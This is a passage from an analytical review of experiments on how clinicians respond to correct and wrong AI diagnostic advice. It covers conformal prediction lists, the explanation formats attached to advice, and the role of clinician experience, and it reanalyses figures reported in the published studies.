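So far every list has had a fixed length. Conformal prediction lets the length vary so that the list contains the correct diagnosis at a rate chosen in advance. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has 99 past patients with known diagnoses. It records the probability that the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis, then sets a cutoff that 90 of those 99 probabilities reach, say 15%. For each new patient, the software lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. One patient may get a single diagnosis at 80%, while another gets three at 40%, 30% and 20%.

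The guarantee holds if new patients resemble the 99, and it is an average over patients, so coverage can be much lower for a group of unusual patients. It is also an average over the possible sets of past patients, which matters when the set is small. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may lead clinicians to rely on too few past cases. With 20 past patients and a target of 90%, the standard formula gives about a 7% chance that true coverage is below 80%.

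In the model, conformal prediction fixes *c* but not *s* or *g*, which depend on the reader. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly criticizes the lack of a clear account of how these lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomized trial with lay people recruited online. The main experiment had 450 participants, divided among three tasks: naming everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Within each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list as closely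 as they could and told participants the coverage, but did not show them the model's ranking.

| Task | Average length of conformal list | Top three contain the answer | Conformal list contains the answer | People choose from top three | People choose from conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99% | 99% |

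People were more accurate with conformal lists than with the top three in all three tasks (P = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with conformal lists and 55.4% with the top three. The model's first choice would have been right 67.2% of the time, so people using either kind of list did worse than if they had always accepted that choice.

The conformal lists were shorter on average, and their length indicated how sure the model was. The trial cannot fully separate the effects of these two advantages. In a follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues made the conformal lists in the emotion task slightly longer, at 2.77 labels on average, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of any given length, but fewer lists had only one item, and people did best on those. This suggests that much of the benefit of conformal lists came from giving a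 single answer when the model was confident, so the result offers little support for always showing five diagnoses.

The last two columns of the table show that in the object task, the top three lacked the answer in 5% of trials, but people chose something outside the list in only 3%. Even if they did so only when the list lacked the answer, they must have picked a wrong item from at least about two in five of the wrong lists. The true share could be much higher, because they may also have rejected lists that contained the answer. For the same reason, it is not very reassuring that people chose something outside the conformal lists about as often as those lists were wrong.

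These tasks also make narrowing less likely than it would be in a clinic. Participants had all 10 or 20 possible answers on the screen, so they never had to recall one that the list omitted. A radiologist who doubts all five suggestions has to think of melanoma herself. Participants also learned the correct answer after every trial, which clinicians rarely do.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got a less favourable result. Their 600 participants, also recruited online, each labelled 16 photographs from a standard collection with a thousand possible labels. They saw either no advice, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal list with a target coverage of 95%. On ordinary photographs, people were less accurate with conformal lists than with the top-one or top-ten display. The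 conformal lists, especially short ones, did better on photographs the researchers had degraded with blur, frost or snow.

The two trials are easier to reconcile when their coverage is compared. In Zhang's, the top ten contained the correct label for 97.9% of ordinary photographs, so the fixed list had higher coverage than the conformal one, and it also showed the model's confidence in each label. More than half of the 25,000 photographs the researchers drew on had conformal lists of at most one label, but about 5% had lists of more than 100. On degraded photographs, however, the fixed displays missed the answer more often, while the conformal lists grew longer and kept their coverage high. People did not seem to appreciate the difference, since they were willing to pay about the same for each kind of advice.

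A more drastic design forbids people to choose anything outside the list, which sets *g* to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people tended to be more accurate with this restriction than with a free choice among 16 labels, when the model was well calibrated. At 95% coverage, if people would otherwise find 45% of missing answers, the restriction improves overall accuracy once it raises *s* by more than 2.4 points. At 80% coverage, the figure for GPT-4's lists, it would have to raise *s* by more than 11 points, and one patient in five would have no chance of a correct diagnosis.

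### Lists and probabilities in medicine

Lay people labelling photographs are a poor stand-in for clinicians, and some medical papers on conformal prediction don't test human readers at all. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that when a cancer classifier's best guess was wrong, the conformal list still contained the correct label 79.7% of the time. In one breast cancer example, the list had three labels, which showed that the tumour's HER2 status (a protein marker that affects the choice of treatment) needed further testing. The 79.7% figure measures how often a list could help a clinician correct a wrong first suggestion, but not how often she would pick the right label from it. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) proposes randomized trials with expert and novice radiologists as future work.

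In an earlier study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) showed clinicians images of skin lesions with different forms of AI advice, including a probability for each of several diagnoses, a single score for the chance that the lesion was malignant, and similar images with known diagnoses. The probabilities improved accuracy more than the similar images did. Spitzer and colleagues cite this paper among studies of visual annotations that mainly help clinicians find a lesion, but it is closer to their own question than that grouping suggests.

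Advice with several diagnoses can therefore help clinicians, at least when the software is good. But a set of probabilities differs from a list of five names in two ways. It shows how far the first diagnosis is ahead of the second, which a ranking does not. And if it covers every diagnosis the clinician can choose, it cannot narrow her search, because nothing is missing. Tschandl and colleagues also gave clinicians deliberately faulty advice, which misled them at every skill level, including experts. Since a display can mislead without leaving anything out, radiologists may have accepted GPT-4's wrong lists so often just because they believed the first diagnosis, rather than because they took the five for a complete set.

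## Explanations attached to correct and wrong advice

An explanation might give a clinician a reason to doubt a wrong first diagnosis that she believes. If it shows that the software relied on the wrong part of an image or on a weak argument, she may notice and consider other diagnoses. But an explanation can also make a wrong suggestion more convincing. If it leads clinicians to accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice, it has made the advice more persuasive without helping them judge it.

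### What a clinician can check

Suppose software reads a chest X-ray and suggests pneumonia. It could support the suggestion in four ways:

- Marked image regions. The software outlines or colours the area that influenced it most. The clinician can check whether that area looks abnormal and whether pneumonia could appear there. A mark over the collarbone would be a warning. A mark over a real shadow tells her less, because a tumour can cast one too.
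- Similar past cases. The software shows earlier X-rays from patients who had pneumonia, and she can compare them with the new one. If it only picks examples with the diagnosis it has suggested, she won't see that the X-ray looks just as much like a tumour.
- Statements about general performance. The software reports, for instance, that it is right for 85% of patients. This helps her decide how much to trust it overall, but gives her nothing to check about this patient.
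- Written reasons. She can check whether the findings in the text are really on the X-ray and in the record. She also has to judge whether they point to pneumonia, which takes medical knowledge.

Researchers often divide explanations into local and global ones, but they define "global" differently. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a global explanation describes how the diagnostic process works, and a local one justifies a particular diagnosis. Prinster and colleagues, whose chest X-ray experiment is described below, use "global" for explanations that show similar past cases.

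Each kind of explanation exposes some errors and hides others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let readers verify individual lesions on the scan, but not how the software used them to assign a cancer stage.

Many studies measure how much clinicians say they trust the software, which is easier than measuring how they respond to its errors. Higher trust is desirable only if the advice is reliable. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found seven medical imaging studies of self-reported trust. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

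Showing clinicians a system's performance figures may lower their trust. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians' trust ratings were an estimated 0.41 points lower when they saw these figures than when they saw the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Lower trust might make clinicians more careful, but overall performance figures can't show them which patients the software is wrong about.

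There is also some evidence that clinicians compare the AI's reasons with their own. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, when the clinician and the AI agreed on an image, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more if its reasons were similar to theirs (correlation 0.087).

### Marked regions and past cases on chest X-rays

Gaube's team followed its 2021 experiment with *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). Radiologists and less specialised physicians each reviewed eight cases with diagnostic advice. Some saw marks on the X-rays showing where the proposed condition was, and others saw them unmarked. The researchers again labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. Accuracy was highest with marked X-rays and the AI label, and the less specialised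 physicians gained most from the marks.

All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it can't show whether marks help physicians catch wrong advice. If the marks made physicians more likely to accept any suggestion, the results would look just as good.

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians both correct and wrong suggestions from a simulated AI. The physicians worked in radiology, internal medicine or emergency medicine, and were randomized to one of two kinds of explanation. One group saw the important regions marked on the X-ray (a local explanation), and the other saw similar images from past cases (a global explanation).

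| Advice | Accuracy with marked regions | Accuracy with past cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | 7.5 points |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 points |

Only the difference with correct advice was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when they saw marked regions. Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly a physician comes to agree or disagree with the advice, which they call simple trust. Marked regions increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong.

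Marked regions helped physicians use correct advice, but neither kind of explanation did much to protect them from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time, though some of those X-rays may have been hard to read even without advice. No group saw the suggestions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made wrong advice more or less harmful.

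### Software that relies on the wrong features

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to see AI predictions with or without marked regions on the chest X-ray. The participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were.

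Some predictions came from a standard model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Marked regions should be particularly useful with biased models, because they can show that a model is relying on features that have little to do with the disease.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how far each kind of prediction changed that.

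| AI predictions | Without marked regions | With marked regions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The marked regions reduced the harm from biased predictions by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes no effect, but its upper end would mean that they prevented well over half of the loss. They probably didn't cause a large additional loss.

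Clinicians could have dismissed many of these predictions by asking whether the marked area was relevant to the suggested disease. Apparently few did so, or few drew the right conclusion. Coloured areas on an X-ray show which parts of the image influenced a model's prediction but not how, so a clinician may assume a sensible reason that played no part in the prediction.

### Four kinds of advice on skin disease

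Written explanations can state the reason for a diagnosis directly. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with marked image regions, similar past cases and a diagnosis with no explanation. All four versions also showed the model's confidence. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, had to write reasons supporting it even when the diagnosis was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures below come from the December 2025 preprint.

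In one experiment, 623 lay people looked at photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw ten correct suggestions and two wrong ones. Their accuracy changed as follows once they had the AI's help:

| Kind of advice | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Marked regions | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
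| Similar past cases | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations gave the largest gain with correct advice and the largest loss with wrong advice. Compared with a bare diagnosis, they widened the gap between results with correct and wrong advice by about 11 points (95% interval 1 to 22). Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant on its own. Still, the pattern is consistent with explanations persuading people without helping them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

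In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. This task was much harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of images. AI advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with a bare diagnosis (25.8 points) and smallest with written reasons (17.7), while marked regions added 21.6 and similar past cases 21.0.

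A separate analysis by whether the AI was right shows how each explanation compared with a bare diagnosis:

| Explanation | Difference from a bare diagnosis, AI correct | Difference from a bare diagnosis, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked regions | −3.5 points | +4.4 points |
| Similar past cases | −4.8 points | +3.9 points |
| Written reasons | −10.0 points (−22.1 to 2.1) | +2.8 points (−9.3 to 14.9) |

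None of these differences was statistically significant. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed at all when the AI was wrong, whatever the format.

According to the preprint's abstract, the physicians were resilient, "benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy", but according to a heading in its results, written reasons did not aid accuracy. These statements are partly compatible, because physicians benefited from AI advice as a whole but written reasons did not measurably improve on a bare diagnosis. The abstract overstates the results if it means that physicians also benefited from wrong advice, since the changes with wrong advice were between 0 and 2.1 points and could easily be chance. Written reasons did appear to help in one way, as physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

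The claim that physicians resisted errors is also weaker than it sounds. Physicians who diagnose 11.5% of images correctly without help can lose at most 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. They gave roughly 380 answers to images with wrong advice, so at that rate only about 44 would have been correct without help, or about 11 for each kind of advice. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, so detecting that switch requires a measure such as excess acceptance.

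The physicians did not follow correct advice closely either. For the four main diseases, the AI was right on eight of the ten images each physician saw, yet with its help physicians put the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time and included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. Many seem to have kept their own first choice and added the AI's below it, as the three-diagnosis format allowed. They may have kept their first diagnosis despite wrong advice because they were reluctant to put any AI suggestion first.

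### Reasons for the right and the wrong medicine

Participants in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had much more opportunity to move away from a correct answer. They were 257 medical students in China, who chose medicines rather than diagnoses. For each of 15 patients, they divided 100 percentage points among five medicines, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The researchers paid them more for putting a high probability on the correct medicine. "Accuracy" in this experiment means that probability, not the percentage of choices that were right.

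The researchers randomized students to advice with or without written reasons. They also showed some students a definite recommendation, such as medicine B, and others two medicines with probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A.

| Advice | AI correct, no reasons | AI correct, with reasons | AI wrong, no reasons | AI wrong, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
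| With probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Both together | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Overall, written reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when GPT-4o was correct and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Both effects were statistically significant. If they stayed the same, reasons would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right for more than about 44% of patients. GPT-4o was right for 73%, and average accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

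The loss was much larger than average among students whose first choice had been the right medicine. They gave that medicine a probability of 35.7% after wrong advice without reasons and 21.3% after wrong advice with reasons. Much of the drop came from the recommendation alone, and adding reasons lowered the probability by another 14 points. When GPT-4o was correct, reasons mainly helped students who had started with the wrong medicine, raising the probability they gave the correct one from 74.6% to 88.4%.

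One patient was a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack years earlier. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right medicine and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation included his cholesterol and triglyceride levels and an argument that statins should come first for patients at very high risk. A student can easily confirm that those levels are in the case description. The correct answer depends on whether they justify that order of treatment, which is harder to judge.

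Khanna and colleagues explain the result by saying that language models write equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong recommendations. This is plausible, but they assumed it in their mathematical model and did not have anyone rate the reasons. They also conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, because reasons lowered students' scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 with a definite recommendation. The published standard errors suggest that the difference between these drops could easily be due to chance. Students who saw reasons with probabilities also still did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw reasons with a definite recommendation (11.6% compared with 7.3%).

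The advice with probabilities also included a second medicine, making it a short ranked list. When GPT-4o's first choice was wrong, its second may have been correct. The better results with probabilities could therefore come from the second medicine rather than the expression of doubt, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

As in the comparison of lists, the number of different errors matters. The main table's totals exactly match each student seeing 11 correct recommendations and four wrong ones, which suggests that all the students saw the same 15 patients. If so, the loss of 4.9 points was measured on four mistakes by GPT-4o. Another table gives 1,156 answers to wrong advice instead of 1,028, so it is not entirely clear how the paper classified advice as right or wrong.

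Khanna and colleagues suggest showing reasons only when the AI is confident. But in their data, recommendations above their confidence cutoff were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% overall. With that cutoff, the proportion of explained recommendations that were persuasive but wrong would be almost as high as if every recommendation were explained.

### Why the results conflict

The four experiments that compared explained with unexplained advice can be put on one scale, as the change in accuracy from adding an explanation:

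| Experiment and participants | Explanation | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians | Marked regions | +1.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Written reasons | −10.0 points | +2.8 points |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written reasons | +4.8 points | −6.5 points |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | Written reasons | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

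Explanations of wrong advice seem to harm lay people and students but not practising clinicians, though some of that difference may not be real. The interval for the primary care physicians runs from a loss of 9.3 points to a gain of 14.9, so they may have lost as much as the students did. The clinicians in Jabbour's study probably did not lose as much as the students, since the largest loss in their interval is 2.7 points, but they saw marked regions rather than written reasons.

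The tasks also differed in how much wrong advice could lower accuracy. Lay people who sorted photographs into two categories were right about 70% of the time without help, and if they rejected the AI's answer, they had only one alternative. The physicians had to name a disease from hundreds of possibilities and were usually wrong without help, so even a very persuasive explanation for wrong advice would barely have lowered their score.

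Skilled readers are better able to see through a bad argument, but they also have more correct answers to give up. Among the medical students, adding reasons to wrong advice lowered performance by 10.0 points in the most accurate quarter and 2.6 points in the least accurate quarter. This doesn't mean the better students were more gullible, because even with the reasons, they gave the correct medicine a higher probability than the weaker students did.

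An explanation's effect also depends on whether readers can check it against something they can see. A mark on an X-ray is easy to compare with the image, but the case for a medicine depends partly on treatment rules that a student may not know. Even an explanation that readers can check can mislead them. For one photograph of a harmless but irregular mole, the classifier suggested melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Harmless irregular moles can look like that too, so a lay person could confirm the observation and become surer of the wrong answer.

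According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely described signs that were not in the photographs. More often, it cited a vague or partial feature as support for the diagnosis it had been given. Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative the explanations were, and they gave some explanations of wrong diagnoses good ratings. Even among these, written reasons lowered lay people's accuracy by 12 points more than marked regions did (95% interval 1 to 23).

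Jabbour's experiment is closer to the opposite case, because the marked regions could show that the model was relying on something irrelevant. This should have made its errors easier to catch, yet clinicians recovered little of the lost accuracy. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when faulty step-by-step reasoning led to them as when the diagnoses were given alone.

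None of these experiments varied the fault in the explanation while keeping the wrong diagnosis the same. Researchers could show two groups of dermatologists the irregular mole with the same wrong diagnosis of melanoma. One group would read an explanation that accurately describes the mole's shape, and the other would read one that cites a colour that is plainly not there. If dermatologists check explanations against the image, the second group should reject the diagnosis more often. If both groups reject it equally often, better explanations are unlikely to help dermatologists catch the software's mistakes.

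## Specialist skill and years of practice

Clinicians can only check a suggestion, or the reasons given for it, against what they already know. More skilled clinicians should therefore catch more of the software's mistakes, and in most experiments they do. But researchers measure skill in several ways, and two commentators on Qazi's trial claim that doctors with more than ten years of practice did worse than less experienced doctors.

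### What counts as experience

Papers on AI advice use "experience" to mean at least four things. Task expertise is training in the specific task tested, such as reading mammograms. Years in practice are all the years a doctor has worked, regardless of the kind of work. Unaided accuracy is how often a doctor gets the study's cases right without help. Training in AI use covers the software and may include no medicine, like the 20-hour course that the physicians in Qazi's study took.

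*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* shows that physicians of the same rank can differ in expertise at a task. The researchers gave five cases of rare blood disease to 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels: physicians just past residency, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Working alone, the attending physicians from other specialties scored significantly lower than the attending haematologists (P = .03), although both groups held the same rank. After everyone saw a language model's candidate diagnoses, the four groups no longer differed significantly. With only seven physicians per group, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies that test clinicians only with advice, because good advice can make clinicians of very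 different skill perform similarly.

How much clinicians gain from AI support also seems to depend more on specialty than on seniority. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, support from a language model multiplied the odds of a correct treatment decision by 3.96 for junior nonspecialists (95% interval 2.64 to 5.96) and by 3.22 for senior nonspecialists (2.13 to 4.87). Expert specialists had no significant gain, perhaps because they were already doing well.

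Neither study examined wrong advice separately. Gaube's 2021 experiment did, and its radiologists accepted fewer wrong diagnoses than physicians with less training in reading chest X-rays did.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists at three levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps decide whether a woman goes back to routine screening or needs further tests. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

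| Readers | Number | Correct rating, correct suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, is the source for the group sizes and for the very experienced readers' average of more than 15 years of experience. Moderate experience made hardly any difference. The protection appears only in the last row, which is based on five people.

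The five very experienced readers had similar scores. The percentages in the wrong-suggestion column fit 11 answers per reader (24 of 121, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55) but not 12, so the analysis seems to have left out one mammogram. If so, only one set of scores for these five fits the published standard deviation of 9.1 points: two readers got four right, one got five and two got six. Their lead over the inexperienced readers has a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 38 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. But even the best of them got nearly half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion wrong.

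The ten correct suggestions at the start, which Sánchez notes served to establish the system's credibility, probably raised all the error rates. A reader who knew nothing about the system beforehand could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92% after seeing it get all ten right (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). It was right on 70% of the next 40 mammograms. Some of the apparent blind deference was therefore a sensible response to a misleading sample. All three groups saw the same ten suggestions, so the sample alone can't explain why their error rates later differed.

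A more serious problem is that nobody read the mammograms without advice. With correct suggestions, the three groups scored within three points of each other, much as the physicians in the haematology study did with the model's help, but their unaided accuracy may have differed widely. As a hypothetical example, if the inexperienced readers would have rated 50% of these mammograms correctly alone and the very experienced readers 75%, wrong suggestions lowered both groups' accuracy by about 30 points, and the experienced readers only started from a higher level. If both groups would have scored 75% alone, the losses were about 55 and 30 points, and experience did protect against the advice.

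Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far readers leaned towards the wrong suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, the score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced group differed significantly from both others. A category that is too high leads to unnecessary tests. In their abstract, the researchers do not claim that experience helped when the suggested category was too low, an error that can delay a cancer diagnosis.

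### Readers who also worked without advice

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes a baseline of readings without AI, which the mammography experiment lacks. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

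| Readers | Without AI | With the false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The groups performed almost equally without AI. With it, the inexperienced readers lost 40 percentage points and the very experienced readers lost none, so a difference in starting skill can't explain the result. This is the clearest evidence that experience itself can protect a reader from wrong advice. But the 30 readings per group presumably came from three readers and ten scans, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible reader could change the pattern.

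*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle ear infections, also reports less automation bias among more experienced clinicians. Its ratio for automation bias, in which values above 1 mean that the AI misled clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis, was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for physicians with up to five years of experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten years and 0.9 for those with more than ten. A second ratio, for keeping a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice, also fell with experience, from 1.1 among students to 0.68 in the most experienced group, so experienced physicians were not simply ignoring the software.

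In that study, as in most, clinicians with more years of practice also had more task expertise. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes a little closer to separating the two. It compared early-stage radiology residents with advanced residents who had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging. When the patient had cancer, a misleading AI estimate nearly halved the early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy, but the advanced residents' accuracy did not change significantly. The advanced residents chose the right management for 88.0% of cancers when the estimate was correct and 96.0% when it was misleading. All of these doctors were still in training, so doctors can resist wrong advice without a decade of practice. The rotation is a plausible cause, though the advanced residents had also spent more time in radiology.

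The researchers note that even with correct estimates, the early-stage residents gave the right BI-RADS category for only 44.0% of cancers, so they did poorly with wrong estimates partly because they were still learning.

### The claim that experienced physicians were more vulnerable

Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda, of the Campus Bio-Medico in Rome, draw the opposite conclusion in a 2026 letter to *NEJM AI* about Qazi's trial. Ciccozzi told LaPresse, an Italian news agency, that physicians with more than ten years of experience were more vulnerable than their younger colleagues to the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. Branda said that physicians follow the machine because its answers sound confident.

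The evidence for this is hard to find. The abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the drop in scores for the whole group but doesn't break it down by years of practice. LaPresse doesn't give the number of experienced physicians, their scores, or an interaction test, which would assess whether the errors harmed one group more than the other. The letter comments on the trial, so it can't independently confirm the trial's results.

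The trial was also too small to show whether experience changed the harm done by the errors. Only 22 physicians saw the flawed advice. If half of them had more than ten years of experience, each half gave 33 answers to cases with errors. If the control group was also evenly split, and physicians got about 60% of these cases right with the errors and 90% without them, the difference in harm between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way, even if all the answers were independent. The estimated harm for the whole group was only about 29 points. An uneven split would widen the margin. Even if the experienced physicians had lost twice as much accuracy as the others, or none at all, the trial could not have detected the difference.

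A real difference could also have more than one explanation. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and experienced physicians may have done so more often. If 80% of them and 60% of the others opened the advice, and a flawed recommendation lowered the score of anyone who read it by 40 points, the experienced group's average would fall by 32 points and the others' by 24, even though both groups were equally easy to mislead. Experienced physicians may also have been more accurate without the flawed advice. If their accuracy fell from 95% to 70% while their juniors' fell from 80% to 60%, they would show a larger drop but still make fewer mistakes.

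Branda goes further and says that training in AI can make some doctors more vulnerable to wrong advice, because feeling competent makes them less careful. That might be true, but Qazi's trial can't show it because it had no untrained group. The letter's practical proposals (independent audits, stress tests before deployment and compulsory review of high-risk decisions) don't depend on either claim.

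Qazi and colleagues recruited 72 AI-trained physicians for their follow-up trial, which again had errors in three of six vignettes. That sample only slightly improves the chance of detecting a difference by experience, and the abstract reports only the overall effect of the remedy they tested.

### Autism referrals

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that underlines relevant behaviours in a child's records and suggests whether the child meets the criteria for autism. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four real cases, two with the program and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. Their decisions were right 62.5% of the time when the program was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

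The study's main result is that completed medical training changed this pattern:

| Program's suggestion | Still in training | Training completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 20 correct (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Correct | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Wrong | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction (P = .031). Without the program, trainees were about as accurate as their seniors (top row). If the bottom row is right, trainees were more willing to abandon their own judgement even though it was just as good.

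But the bottom row contains only ten decisions, and an exact test of those alone gives P = .08. They also come from only two cases, one of which was flawed. The researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child, River, had autism, while the program suggested that River did not. With that suggestion, neither of the two trainees and two of the four trained clinicians decided correctly. Without it, three of four trainees and neither of the two trained clinicians did. In this case, trainees did worse with the wrong advice and trained clinicians did better, a pattern one would expect from very small numbers.

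When the suggestions were correct, the trained clinicians got 9 of 16 decisions right (56%) and the trainees got 11 of 16. A gap of two decisions doesn't need a psychological explanation, though Leroy and colleagues interpret the trained clinicians' result as scepticism that may have become excessive.

### Endoscopists and Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and its precursors in 96 videos of the condition, with and without AI. They classed four of the endoscopists as experts and 18 as non-experts. The experts had practised for 15 years on average and the non-experts for ten, so a "non-expert" here could easily belong to the experienced group in another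 study.

They found no significant difference between the groups in over-reliance. Their published counts allow a closer look:

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before AI advice, all decisions | 509 of 752 (68%) | 201 of 282 (71%) |
| Correct before the advice, where the AI was wrong | 52 of 112 (46%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Correct answers given up after wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
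| Wrong answers corrected after correct advice | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |

The harmful switch rate, in the third row, is almost identical in the two groups, and wrong advice lowered overall accuracy by about ten points in each. But that row includes only 18 expert answers, so the difference between the rates has a margin of error of about 25 points either way, and the true expert rate could be much lower.

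Without AI, the experts were hardly better than the non-experts (top row), and they were no better on the videos the AI got wrong. This may explain the similarity more simply, since people who know about equally much about a set of cases are about equally able to spot a mistake in them.

Experts did use correct advice less well than non-experts. When the AI was right, they were significantly more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one (P = .042). Roser and colleagues suggest that experts distrust algorithms, but the difference rests on 11 such changes, five by experts and six by non-experts. The decision counts also work out to exactly 47 per person for six experts and 16 non-experts, whereas the text reports four and 18, so two people may have moved between groups somewhere in the analysis.

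### Possible reasons for the disagreement

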